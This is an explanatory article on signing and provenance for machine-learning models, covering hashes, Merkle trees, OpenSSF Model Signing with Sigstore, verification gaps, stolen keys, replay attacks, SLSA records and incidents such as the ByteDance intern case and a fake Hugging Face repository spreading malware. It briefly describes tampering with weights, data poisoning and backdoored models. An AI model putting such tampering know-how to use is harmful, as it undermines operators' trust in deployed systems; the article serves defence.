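# Signed Provenance and Integrity Monitoring for Machine-Learning Models and Data

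## What can be changed in a machine-learning system, and by whom?

Signed provenance and integrity monitoring are two related ways of checking whether the files in a machine-learning system are the ones that their makers produced and their operators approved. An asset here is any file or data on which the system's behaviour depends. A provenance record is a set of signed statements about who made an asset, from which inputs and by which process. Integrity monitoring means repeatedly comparing an asset with its approved version. Both practices come from ordinary software, where developers have long signed their releases.

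The best-known asset is the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts until the model does its task. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weight file. A reviewer of source code may spot an added line, but a few thousand altered numbers among eight billion look like all the others. Watching the model run is of limited help. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, notes that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may show only across many interactions. It therefore makes sense to check the files themselves, which requires knowing where they have been.

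### From raw data to accelerator memory

In a typical hypothetical case, a company wants a model to answer its customers' questions and starts from an open model that another firm, the publisher, trained and released. Along the way, the model crosses a series of trust boundaries, which are points where an asset passes between people, organisations, machines or processes that are not under the same control.

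The publisher first collects text from the web, so whoever controls a page controls what the publisher downloads from it. This may be a stranger who bought an expired domain name that a published dataset still points to, as Gan and Ghodsi describe in *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets.

The data then go to a cluster of accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the training calculations. Several teams usually share such a cluster, and training runs save intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to shared storage. The boundaries at this stage are within the publisher's organization, between the people who prepare data, write training code and administer the machines. Any of them may be able to alter data, code, settings or checkpoints. Outsiders can also get in through software that the publisher did not write. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper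 on the supply chain of open models, lists training with a vulnerable version of a framework among the risks. CoSAI adds that a malicious or compromised insider can tamper with a finished model between the end of training and publication.

Next the publisher uploads the model to a hub, a website such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or ModelScope that stores and distributes models and datasets. Gan and Ghodsi consider an attacker on the connection between publisher and hub, one on the connection between hub and user, and one who has taken over the hub itself. The last has the widest reach, since a compromised hub can serve an altered file to everyone, or to a single customer while everyone else gets the true one. (Hugging Face disclosed a break-in in July 2026.)

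Our company downloads the model and deliberately changes it. It first fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of its own examples. Then it quantises the result, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. In CoSAI's terms, the company is now a producer as well as a consumer. It can no longer use the simplest check, comparing its file with the publisher's, because the two have almost no bytes in common. Only a record of the steps in between can connect them.

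The company puts the approved version in its registry, an internal catalogue from which its servers fetch models. At this point the development team hands the model over to operations, and anyone who can overwrite a registry entry can decide which model customers will talk to. The files are then copied to a server's disk, where the machine's administrators, other programs with enough privileges and, in a rented data centre, the data centre's staff can access them.

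The last handover is from disk to accelerator memory. Files usually pass through the CPU's memory, where a checking program can read them. Gan and Ghodsi point out that newer transfer methods such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect skip that step and load a model straight from storage into the GPU. A checking program that runs on the CPU then never reads the bytes that the model uses.

Weights can change at this stage without an attack, because disks fail and memory cells sometimes flip a bit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips change a weight by less than one per cent and may never matter.

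### The assets besides the weights

A system needs more than a weight file to answer questions. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a table. If someone swaps the entries for "now" and "not" in that table, the model receives a different sentence from the one the customer typed, even though every weight is intact. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions and settings. The server may also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights produced by fine-tuning, on top of an unchanged base model. In use, the system adds a prompt with standing instructions and may add passages from a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents.

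Prompts and retrieval indexes deserve more attention than they tend to get, because people outside engineering edit them, often daily. For example, a support manager who corrects a refund rule in the document store legitimately changes the system's behaviour without retraining the model.

Code can also be changed, including training scripts, conversion tools, and the program that serves the model. Some model files contain code themselves. A file in pickle, an old Python format for saving objects, can run instructions when a program loads it, so an attacker may only need to replace one file to replace a model with malware, an attack that *Position* describes. CoSAI gives a ban on all models in pickle format as an example of a sensible deployment policy.

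### Updates, accidents and unauthorised changes

Most changes to these assets are legitimate. A change is authorised if a stated policy permits both the party making it and the process used, and if it is recorded as such. A change that fails any of these conditions is unauthorised. For example, if an engineer who is permitted to release models copies new weights onto the production server by hand because the release process is slow, the change is unauthorised, even though it may well be an improvement.

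Files can also be corrupted without anyone changing them, for example by an interrupted download or a flipped bit. Accidental corruption calls for a different response from an authorised update or an intrusion, such as fetching the file again or replacing the disk, but the bytes alone rarely show which of the three has happened. Comparing the file with the approved version shows only that they differ. To tell an update from an intrusion, an organisation must record in advance who may change what and keep its list of approved versions current. Without such a policy, it can detect changes but has no basis for calling any of them unauthorised.

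### An internal boundary: the ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported the company's account and the rumours that had forced it to respond. Posts on Chinese social media described an intern who injected code and altered parameters on a group of GPU machines, then sat in meetings about the damage "pretending to be clueless". The article's headline presents a $10 million loss as fact. ByteDance said that claims of such losses and of 8,000 affected GPUs were seriously exaggerated, and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

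Most of the detail that came out later is from ByteDance's side. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, relays an internal notice of November 2024. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the training runs of one of the team's research projects. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* put the company's damages claim at 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). In the same report, he admits shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and concedes that this was wrong.

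Gan and Ghodsi cite the case as an attack on models that succeeded because authenticity checks were missing, which goes further than the public record. According to the company, the changes were to code. A check on finished weights or datasets would have missed them, but comparing the code that each run loaded with the version the team had reviewed might have caught them. According to the intern, he stopped a running program, which alters no file, so comparing files would not have revealed it.

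The intern was already inside the company's security boundary. He had worked there since 2021 and could reach a shared cluster without breaking in. The case also shows how hard it can be to establish who made a change. Company insiders told the portal that he at first denied everything, blamed a different intern and reported the accusations to the police as slander. Records that tie each change to one person's key can help in such a dispute, provided that colleagues don't share accounts.

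星岛头条's *AI算法工程師做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a second, cruder Chinese case. A Beijing engineer's department had moved to a new server cluster and lost permission to use the old one, but his old login still worked. In September 2024 he used it to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff took 17 hours to notice and stop the command, which by then had deleted 89 terabytes of training material and models. A change of a few bytes could be even harder to notice.

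### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

The comparison of files rests on cryptographic hash functions. Such a function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, the digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest has 256 bits whether the input is one word or a 16-gigabyte weight file. The same bytes always give the same digest; change one bit and the new digest bears no visible relation to the old one. Gan and Ghodsi name two security properties. Collision resistance means that it is difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and preimage resistance means that it is difficult to find an input for a given digest. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than digests. But finding any pair by trial and error takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts with a 256-bit digest, and matching the digest of one particular file takes around 2²⁵⁶. (Older functions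 such as MD5 have lost their collision resistance, and nobody should rely on them for this.)

An operator can record the digest of an approved file as the reference digest and later compute the digest of the copy in use. If the two digests match, the copy is for all practical purposes identical to the approved file.

A digital signature adds evidence of origin that a digest lacks. It uses a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Write *H*(*m*) for the digest of a file *m*. The holder computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)). Anyone else can run Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), which returns "valid" only if the matching private key produced *s* for that digest. Forging a valid *s* without the private key is infeasible. The signature is linked to a key, not a person, so a certificate or some other trusted record has to connect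 the key with a name. A thief who has the private key can also produce valid signatures. Model signing applies this procedure to all the files of a model together.

With very large assets a single digest is awkward, because checking any part means reading the whole. A Merkle tree gets round this. Divide the data into eight blocks, *M*₁ to *M*₈, and compute a digest for each, *L*₁ = *H*(*M*₁) and so on. These are the leaves. Then join neighbouring digests and hash each pair, and repeat until one digest remains, the root *R*:

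```
                    R
             /             \
         N1-4               N5-8
        /    \             /    \
     N12      N34       N56      N78
     / \      / \       / \      / \
   L1   L2  L3   L4   L5   L6  L7   L8
```

If someone alters block 3, its leaf *L*₃ changes, and so do *N*₃₄, *N*₁₋₄ and *R*. The other eleven digests stay the same. The root therefore commits to all eight blocks, and after an authorised update to one block the owner recomputes four of the fifteen digests. Gan and Ghodsi also value the structure because a computer can hash all the blocks in parallel, whereas the older chained construction has to hash them in order.

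Suppose a user holds block 3 and a trusted copy of *R*, and wants to check the block without fetching the other seven. The user needs only three helper digests, *L*₄, *N*₁₂ and *N*₅₋₈. The user computes *L*₃ from the block, then *N*₃₄ = *H*(*L*₃, *L*₄), then *N*₁₋₄ = *H*(*N*₁₂, *N*₃₄), and finally *H*(*N*₁₋₄, *N*₅₋₈), which must equal *R*. The helper digests can come from anyone, even the attacker, because a false block could match *R* only if there were a hash collision somewhere along the path. The number of helper digests grows very slowly with the number of blocks, so a dataset of 1,048,576 blocks needs only 20, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

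An integrity check depends on where the trusted value comes from. Many downloads include a small text file with the digest of the large file next to it. This works well for detecting a broken transfer, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can write to the same folder, because he can replace the weights, compute the digest of his own version and overwrite the text file. The user's check then passes. A signature helps only if the private key is out of the attacker's reach and the user already knows whose public key to expect. If the user takes the public key from the same folder as the signature, the attacker can sign his version with his own key and replace both files. Whether a check detects tampering therefore depends on what else the attacker can write to besides the asset.

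| Source of the change | Where it can act | What a check should not rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Files in transit to or from a hub | A digest sent over the same connection |
| Compromised hub | Everything that the hub stores and serves | Digests, keys or model pages on that hub |
| Insider | Whatever the insider's account can write: data, code, checkpoints, registry entries | Records that the same account can edit, or a signing key that it can use |
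| Hardware fault | Disk or memory, at any time | A check that finished before the fault |

### Three claims that a signature can seem to settle at once

Three separate claims can be made about a signed model: that its bytes are unchanged, that its recorded history is true, and that it behaves safely. People may take a valid signature as proof of all three. CoSAI similarly divides signed claims into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim records the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim attributes a quality to it, such as a benchmark score. Each claim holds "as attested by identity A".

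Anyone with a reference digest from a trustworthy source can compute whether an artifact's bytes have changed. Its recorded history can't be verified this way, because a signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is correct. A publisher that trained on data it had no right to use can leave that dataset out of the record and sign the rest, and every signature will verify. CoSAI suggests that consumers who catch a false claim should trust its signer less from then on, which is reasonable but depends on someone catching the false claim.

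A model with an accurate provenance record can still be unsafe. Its training data may carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain input triggers, and a publisher who doesn't know about it can record every step honestly. A signed test score covers only the inputs tested, which are unlikely to include an attacker's trigger. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data, but in the same paper it describes signing as a guarantee that nobody has altered a model's "intended behavior". That wording overstates what signing protects, because the signature covers only the files that the producer signed. The company in the example can change what its customers are told by editing one line of an unsigned prompt.

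## How does a signature reveal that a model was altered?

A model signature covers a list of files and their digests, so anyone can later check a copy of the model against the list. This check is simple, but it is harder to make sure that the list is complete, that the right party signed it, and that it is still current.

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format is a common way to write and sign such lists. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security. The format builds on Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services under the same foundation.

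### From four files to one signature

A small model might consist of a configuration file, a tokenizer and two files of weights (publishers usually split large weight files into parts, called shards). The signing tool first computes a digest of each file. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, it can use the hash functions SHA-256 or BLAKE2, and can hash a file whole or in portions. Separate digests allow parallel hashing, as with the leaves of a Merkle tree. CoSAI explains that they also let users check only the files they will load, which is useful when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

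The tool then writes a manifest, which ties the four files together by listing them with their digests. CoSAI warns that files signed separately can become mismatched. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer and every signature would still verify.

OMS writes the manifest as a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which gives names and digests; a predicate, which holds the signer's claims about the subject; and a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim. In the documentation of the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the subjects are pairs of file path and digest, and the predicate type marks the statement as a model signature. The tool also puts the manifest into a canonical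 form, with a fixed order and notation, because listing the same files in a different order would change the digest.

Next comes the envelope. DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, holds the statement (the payload), a label for its type, and the signature. The private key signs more than the payload. It signs this string:

```
"DSSEv1"  length of type  type  length of payload  payload
```

Because the type label is part of the signed string, nobody can present the same bytes as another kind of document. The lengths stop an attacker from moving the boundary between the label and the payload.

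Finally, the tool puts the envelope into a Sigstore bundle, a file that also contains verification material used to check the signature. For a conventional certificate, this material is the chain of certificates leading up to an authority the user trusts. For a signature made through Sigstore, it is a short-lived certificate and proof that a public log contains the signing event. If the signer used a key without a certificate, the user must already have the public key.

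```
Sigstore bundle
  verification material: certificates, log proof
  DSSE envelope
    payload type
    payload: in-toto statement
      subject:   config.json       digest 1
                 tokenizer.json    digest 2
                 weights-1         digest 3
                 weights-2         digest 4
      predicate type: model signature
      predicate: optional further claims
    signature over payload type and payload
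```

The bundle is a separate file next to the model. CoSAI prefers this to putting signatures inside model files, because that would require changing a growing number of model formats. It also considered other manifest formats, such as SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, but judged that they do more than a model signature needs.

### Checking the signature

Verification has three steps, and CoSAI puts checking the signer's identity first. Before checking any files, the user decides whose signature to accept. Sigstore's model verification command requires an expected identity, such as an e-mail address, and the identity provider that vouches for it. The tool checks that a trusted authority issued the signer's certificate and that the identity in the certificate matches the expected one.

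It then checks the signature on the statement with the public key in that certificate. It can trust the list only after this check. Finally, it hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the listed digests.

Write *P* for the set of paths in the manifest and *d*ₚ for the digest listed for path *p*. Write *P*′ for the set of paths on disk and *f*′ₚ for the file found at *p*. A strict verifier accepts the model only if all of these hold:

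1. the signer's identity is one that the user's policy allows for this model;
2. Verify(public key, signed string, signature) returns "valid";
3. *P*′ = *P*, and *H*(*f*′ₚ) = *d*ₚ for every *p* in *P*.

The third condition has two parts, and tools sometimes relax the first.

### One changed byte, one extra file

Suppose that somebody changes one byte in the second weight shard after signing. The digests below are invented and cut to eight characters.

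| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest of the copy on disk |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3f9a12c7 | 3f9a12c7 |
| tokenizer.json | b07ce541 | b07ce541 |
| weights-1 | 51de8803 | 51de8803 |
| weights-2 | e824f96a | 0c6b3d15 |

The identity check passes. The signature check also passes, because the signature covers the manifest, which is intact. The tool detects the change only when it hashes the fourth file. A program that checked the bundle's signature but skipped the hashing would report success on a corrupted model.

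The attacker might write the altered file's digest, 0c6b3d15, into the manifest. All four digests would then match, but the signature check would fail because the publisher signed the original statement. If the attacker signs the new statement with his own key, the digest and signature checks pass but the identity check fails. To pass all three, he needs the publisher's key or account, or a user who doesn't check the identity.

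In the second case he leaves the four files alone and adds a fifth, an adapter. If the serving program loads any adapter it finds in the model's folder, the model now behaves differently. Every file in the manifest still matches, so a verifier that checks only those files misses the adapter. This is why condition 3 also compares the two sets of paths.

IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide to checking the company's Granite models, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their local copy. But these checks often exclude some files. IBM's command skips those that the version-control program git keeps in the folder. A signer can also leave out chosen files, such as README.md in an example from the Sigstore library's documentation. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option for ignoring files in the folder that are not in the manifest. These exceptions are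 convenient because people add notes and logs to model folders, but they are safe only if the serving program never reads the ignored files, which somebody has to check for each program. Alternatively, users can copy only the files in the manifest to a clean folder and load the model from there.

Verification can also fail without an attack. IBM asks users to download the weight files through git's extension for large files before they start, because git otherwise leaves small placeholder files in their place, which have different digests.

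### When a thief has the key or the account

OMS accepts several kinds of signing credentials, and the consequences of theft differ for each. The simplest is a bare key pair that the publisher creates once and uses for years. A thief who copies the private key can sign any model and write any date into the statement. Users will accept these signatures until they remove the old public key, and the publisher may not know who those users are. The signing tool also supports keeping the key in a hardware device, so that an intruder on the publisher's machine may be able to request signatures but can't copy the key.

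CoSAI cites the 2020 SolarWinds incident as an example of leaked signing keys. That doesn't fit the usual account, in which intruders altered the software while the company was building it and the company then signed the result, so a better-protected key would not have helped.

People are also bad at retiring keys. Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, examined 208,546 public keys that developers had registered on GitHub. Only 2.81% had an expiry date. Of those, 3,096 had expired by the end of 2025, and the owners had left 99.81% of the expired keys unrevoked. Expiry still gives some protection, because a tool should reject new signatures from an expired key. However, nearly all the keys with an expiry date were OpenPGP keys, and whoever holds an OpenPGP primary key can extend its date.

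A certificate improves on a bare key because an authority confirms that the key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. If a thief steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and it eventually expires anyway. But revocation protects only users whose tools check for it, and a thief can get around expiry by backdating a signature to a time when the certificate was still valid. Users can't tell a backdated signature from a genuine old one unless an independent party recorded the time of signing.

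Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with short-lived ones. The signer, whether a person or an automated training job, first authenticates through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to the signer's identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The public log records the signing, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

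A stolen key is now of very little use to a thief, who can do much more with the publisher's account. He can log in as the publisher, obtain a genuine certificate in the publisher's name and sign an altered model, which passes all three steps of verification. Once the publisher recovers the account, the thief can't sign anything more, but the models he has already signed still verify, so users have to reject them by digest.

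If a rogue insider signs a model, a company monitoring the log can see the signature, but users may have downloaded the model by then. Sigstore's claim that monitoring means the insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company" is therefore too strong. Sigstore's older description of the tool, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, makes the more modest claim that signers who watch the log can notice signing events they did not expect.

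When a developer edits code on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the change with its own key and displays a "Verified" badge. Shittu and colleagues point out that this signature shows only that the change came from a logged-in session, so a thief with the developer's password gets the badge too. The password alone would not let the thief sign with a key kept on the developer's own machine. Sigstore doesn't sign with a single platform key, but its signatures also depend on the login. Publishers who use it should protect their accounts at least as carefully as they would have protected a key, for example by using a hardware token to log in.

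| Credential | What the thief needs | What the thief can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived bare key | The private key | Sign any model, with any date | Every user drops the old public key |
| Conventional certificate | The private key | Sign in the certified name | Revocation or expiry, if users' tools check both and know when signing took place |
| Sigstore certificate | The login account or control of the release job | Get new certificates in the publisher's name | The publisher recovers the account, and users reject what the thief signed |

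The signing identity can be narrower than a person's e-mail address. Python's package index, PyPI, expects each package to come from a registered publisher. PyPA's *Attestation internals* gives the example of a specific release workflow in a specific GitHub repository. An attacker who takes over another account in the organisation can't sign under that identity unless the account has permission to change or trigger the workflow.

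### A valid signature from the wrong publisher

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that a second repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, soon appeared with the same description.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malicious code that the security company found on 7 May. The copy kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation and differed from the original in one instruction, which told users to run a script called loader.py or, on Windows, start.bat. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about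 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names following two patterns that looked automatically generated.

HiddenLayer does not discuss signatures, but checking only that a signature was valid would not have exposed this attack. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed every file in their repository. The digests would have matched and the signature would have been valid, because the files were exactly the ones Open-OSS had published. The attack fails if the user demands a signature from OpenAI, but this requires OpenAI to sign the model and the user to know which identity OpenAI signs with.

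As with a public key, the user has to get that identity from somewhere the impostor doesn't control, such as the publisher's website or a list that the user's company maintains. Binding each repository to its owner's identity, as PyPI does with packages, would not have been enough either. It would stop Open-OSS from signing for openai/privacy-filter, but Open-OSS could still validly sign its own repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

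The script's function for fetching the malicious command was called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, and one of the first things it did was turn off the identity check on the server it contacted. A reassuring message from code inside a download is not evidence that the download is safe. The user needs a verifier from a separate source and has to run it before running anything in the folder. The script also fetched its command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could replace the malware without editing the repository, and daily comparisons of the repository's files would not have detected the replacement.

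### An old version with a good signature

Suppose a publisher releases version 1 of a model in January, discovers a serious fault and releases version 2 in March. An attacker who controls a hub, or a company's internal registry, continues to offer version 1 as the latest version, with its original signature. The expected publisher signed it, the signature is valid and all the digests match. The three steps don't check whether version 1 is still the right model to use.

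This is a replay attack, and it is possible because signatures stay valid over time, which is also what makes them convenient. If users verify signatures and know which signer to expect, CoSAI is roughly right that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model. But a compromised distributor can still choose which genuine version each user gets. Expiring certificates don't prevent this if users are meant to accept signatures made before the expiry.

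The operator's most direct defence is to record the digest of the approved version and reject everything else, including older releases with valid signatures. This suits a company that already approves each model before deployment, but it works less well for automatic updates because someone has to approve each new digest before any machine can install it.

Another defence is to put a version number inside the signed statement. The user's tool records the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. A number in the file name or on the model page does not work, because the attacker can edit both. An OMS signature need not contain a version number. Maruseac and colleagues listed custom fields as optional and said support would come later, so a publisher and its users would have to agree on the field and on how the tool uses it.

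A newly installed server has no record of earlier versions, so an attacker can give it version 1 undetected. Software updaters address this with short-lived signed statements that name the current version. The Update Framework, an open design for secure updates, has made this approach common. If the statement expires after 24 hours, an attacker can keep a server on an old version for at most a day before the server detects that it has no valid statement. But the publisher must sign a new statement every day, usually with a key on a machine connected to the internet, and an outage of more than a day stops updates even without an attack.

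These defences must still allow a deliberate return to an older model. If version 2 is worse, an operator may want version 1 back within minutes. The publisher can then sign a new statement, number 3, that points to the digests of version 1. The statement number still goes up, so the tool accepts the old files, which an authorised party has chosen this time.

### How many publishers sign?

The clearest case of adoption is NGC, the catalogue through which the chip maker NVIDIA distributes models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. Its system signs each version just before publication and shows a "Signed" badge on the model's page, so the signature cannot reveal changes made between training and publication. For example, the signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a badge, shows that NVIDIA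 published this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are the ones Meta released.

Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user downloads the model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature from the same NGC service, so an attacker who fully controlled the service could replace all three. A careful user would download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it for later downloads.

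IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, partly to get feedback from users. Sigstore says it designed its library so that hubs such as Hugging Face and Google's Kaggle could integrate it and check models on upload, but it does not indicate that Kaggle had begun checking signatures.

The best numbers on Hugging Face are old. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signatures on packages with at least five versions. In 2023 their results were:

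| Registry | Items signed | Valid among the signed | Rule or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% | Signing is mandatory |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% | Built-in signing tool |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% | Signing withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% | No stated policy |

On Hugging Face, signatures applied to commits, each a single recorded change to a repository. About 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Even a valid signature covered only one change, whereas an OMS signature covers the whole set of files. Hugging Face also did not publish the signers' public keys and declined to give them to the researchers. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the hub's own badge, which they could not trust if the hub was compromised.

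The study predates OMS, and there seems to be no newer public count of signed models on Hugging Face or of users who verify them, so the current figure could be much higher.

What the study says about causes is probably more durable than its percentages. Rules made the largest difference to how many people signed. Tools made the difference to whether they did it correctly: Docker's tool doesn't let a user upload a bad signature, whereas on Maven Central and PyPI nearly all failures had to do with missing, expired, revoked or otherwise bad keys. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing in any of the registries. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as average to have its next one signed, so the first signature seems to be the main hurdle. (Maintainers who care about signing may simply do it every time, which would produce the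 same pattern.)

The GitHub study by Shittu and colleagues is more recent, but it covers program code, not models. The researchers followed 71,694 developers through 16.1 million commits in public repositories. About 24% of the commits were signed, including those made on GitHub's website, where GitHub signs automatically. Among the remaining commits, about 5% were signed. Only 6% of the developers who worked outside the website had ever signed a commit outside it, and 42% of these later went back to unsigned commits. The few who signed everything had a median of 11 commits.

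About one in eight of the signatures made outside the website failed GitHub's verification. In three quarters of these failures, GitHub didn't have the key on record. A scheme that treats a missing or failed signature as a sign of attack would therefore raise mostly false alarms. These failures also support the case for signing automatically in the release process, as NVIDIA does, so that no individual has to remember to sign.

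Sigstore's login-based approach removes much of the trouble with keys but shifts some of the difficulty to users. *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) classified about 3,900 problem reports from November 2021 to November 2025 on five signing tools, including Sigstore. The complaints concentrated on verification, configuring policies and fitting the tools into other systems. Reports declined for most of the tools, but trouble with release pipelines persisted or grew.

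The text of IBM's guide gives the expected identity as an e-mail address in lower case, but the command below it has the same address with capital letters. Mail programs normally ignore the difference, but a verifier that compares the two strings exactly would accept only one of them.

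## What can a provenance record say about how a model was made?

A provenance record covers the finished model files, as a model signature does, and also how they were made. It contains what CoSAI calls a provenance claim, in which identity A attests that process P made model X from inputs I. Like integrity and property claims, a provenance claim is only as trustworthy as identity A.

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for signing. At the lowest level, a publisher signs a model as an opaque block of bytes. At the middle level, signatures also link the model to its dependencies, such as a base model. At the highest level, signed statements describe how the model was made and its properties in a structured form, so that a program can apply a company's rules to them, for example by rejecting any model trained on an untrusted dataset. The OMS signing library did not yet support signed provenance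 statements when CoSAI published this scheme in September 2025. A company's suppliers will probably be at different levels for years, and CoSAI advises planning for chains with gaps.

### The contents of one record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an OpenSSF specification for ordinary software that includes a format for provenance records. It recommends the in-toto statement as the wrapper. The subject identifies the output, and the predicate describes how it came about. For the company that fine-tunes an open model to answer its customers' questions, a simplified record with invented values could look like this:

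```
subject      support model       digest e2d7
process      fine-tuning job, version 3
parameters   code version 41c9, settings file 8, two passes over the data
inputs       base model          digest a90b
             company's examples  digest 55f0
builder      the company's training platform
```

in-toto matches subjects purely by digest. Renaming a file therefore doesn't separate it from its record, and the record doesn't apply to a different file that has the same name. If a subject lists digests from several hash functions, one matching digest is enough, so users have to decide which functions they accept. Otherwise an attacker could rely on a match under a weak one. A model usually consists of several files, and CoSAI suggests computing a root digest over all of them, which other records can then use to refer to the whole model.

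The person who starts the job chooses its parameters, so SLSA treats them as untrusted. The verifier has to compare them with expected values and should reject any it doesn't recognise. An engineer who fine-tunes with an unreviewed version of the code still gets a valid record, but that record is useful only if somebody has written down which version the company approved. Training jobs can have hundreds of settings. SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a version-controlled file, so one comparison covers them all.

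The builder field stands for everything users must trust for the record to be accurate, including the platform's software, hardware and staff. Users should accept only certain combinations of signer and builder. For example, they might accept GitHub's signature on a record from its own build service but not on one from Google's.

### What SLSA requires of the builder

The current version, SLSA 1.2, has three build levels above zero:

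| Level | What the builder must do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate a provenance record automatically; a signature is optional | Against mistakes |
| 2 | Run the job on a hosted platform that generates and signs the record itself | Against changes after the build |
| 3 | Also isolate jobs from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach | Against changes during the build |

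A level 1 record is trivial to forge. At level 2, an engineer can no longer write the record on a laptop, although a deliberate attack on the platform may still be easy. Level 3 is meant to protect against attacks on the build itself, such as the SolarWinds attack.

These levels fit machine learning imperfectly. Even at level 3, the list of inputs only has to be complete on a "best effort" basis, so the record could omit a dataset that the training job downloaded halfway through. Level 3 also allows a job to call an outside service. A small job on a well-protected platform could therefore send the training to a GPU cluster elsewhere and still receive a level 3 record for the weights that come back. Users would need to check whether the builder field covers that cluster.

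The levels also don't cover a job's inputs. A model fine-tuned on a level 3 platform is at level 3 even if the base model's origin is unknown. SLSA leaves inputs out because, if every input had to reach the same level first, nobody could make progress until the earliest suppliers had. But a buyer who sees "level 3" on a fine-tuned model could easily assume that it covers the base model too.

### A chain of four records

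Suppose the company has fine-tuned and quantised its model. Four records connect the file on its servers with the publisher's training data. The digests are again invented:

| Output | Output digest | Input digests | Process | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 7c41 | 0d92 (raw web text) | Filtering | Publisher |
| Base model | a90b | 7c41 | Training | Publisher |
| Fine-tuned model | e2d7 | a90b, 55f0 (company's examples) | Fine-tuning | Company |
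| Quantised model | 18c6 | e2d7 | Conversion to 4 bits | Company |

Let *o*ᵢ be the output digest in record *i* and *I*ᵢ its set of input digests. The chain holds for a file *f* if *H*(*f*) = *o*₄, *o*₃ is in *I*₄, *o*₂ is in *I*₃, *o*₁ is in *I*₂, and an accepted party validly signed each record. A verifier needs only the quantised file and the four short records. It computes the digest 18c6 from the file, finds the record with that output, looks up the record for its input, and continues back to the dataset without downloading the dataset or the base model.

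Now suppose an intruder replaces the base model in the company's registry with an altered copy, whose digest is 6b3e, before fine-tuning. The training platform hashes the file it loads and lists 6b3e as an input. The company then signs valid records for the fine-tuned and quantised models, which both have new digests. But the verifier finds no record from the publisher with 6b3e as its output, because the intruder can write such a record but can't sign it as the publisher.

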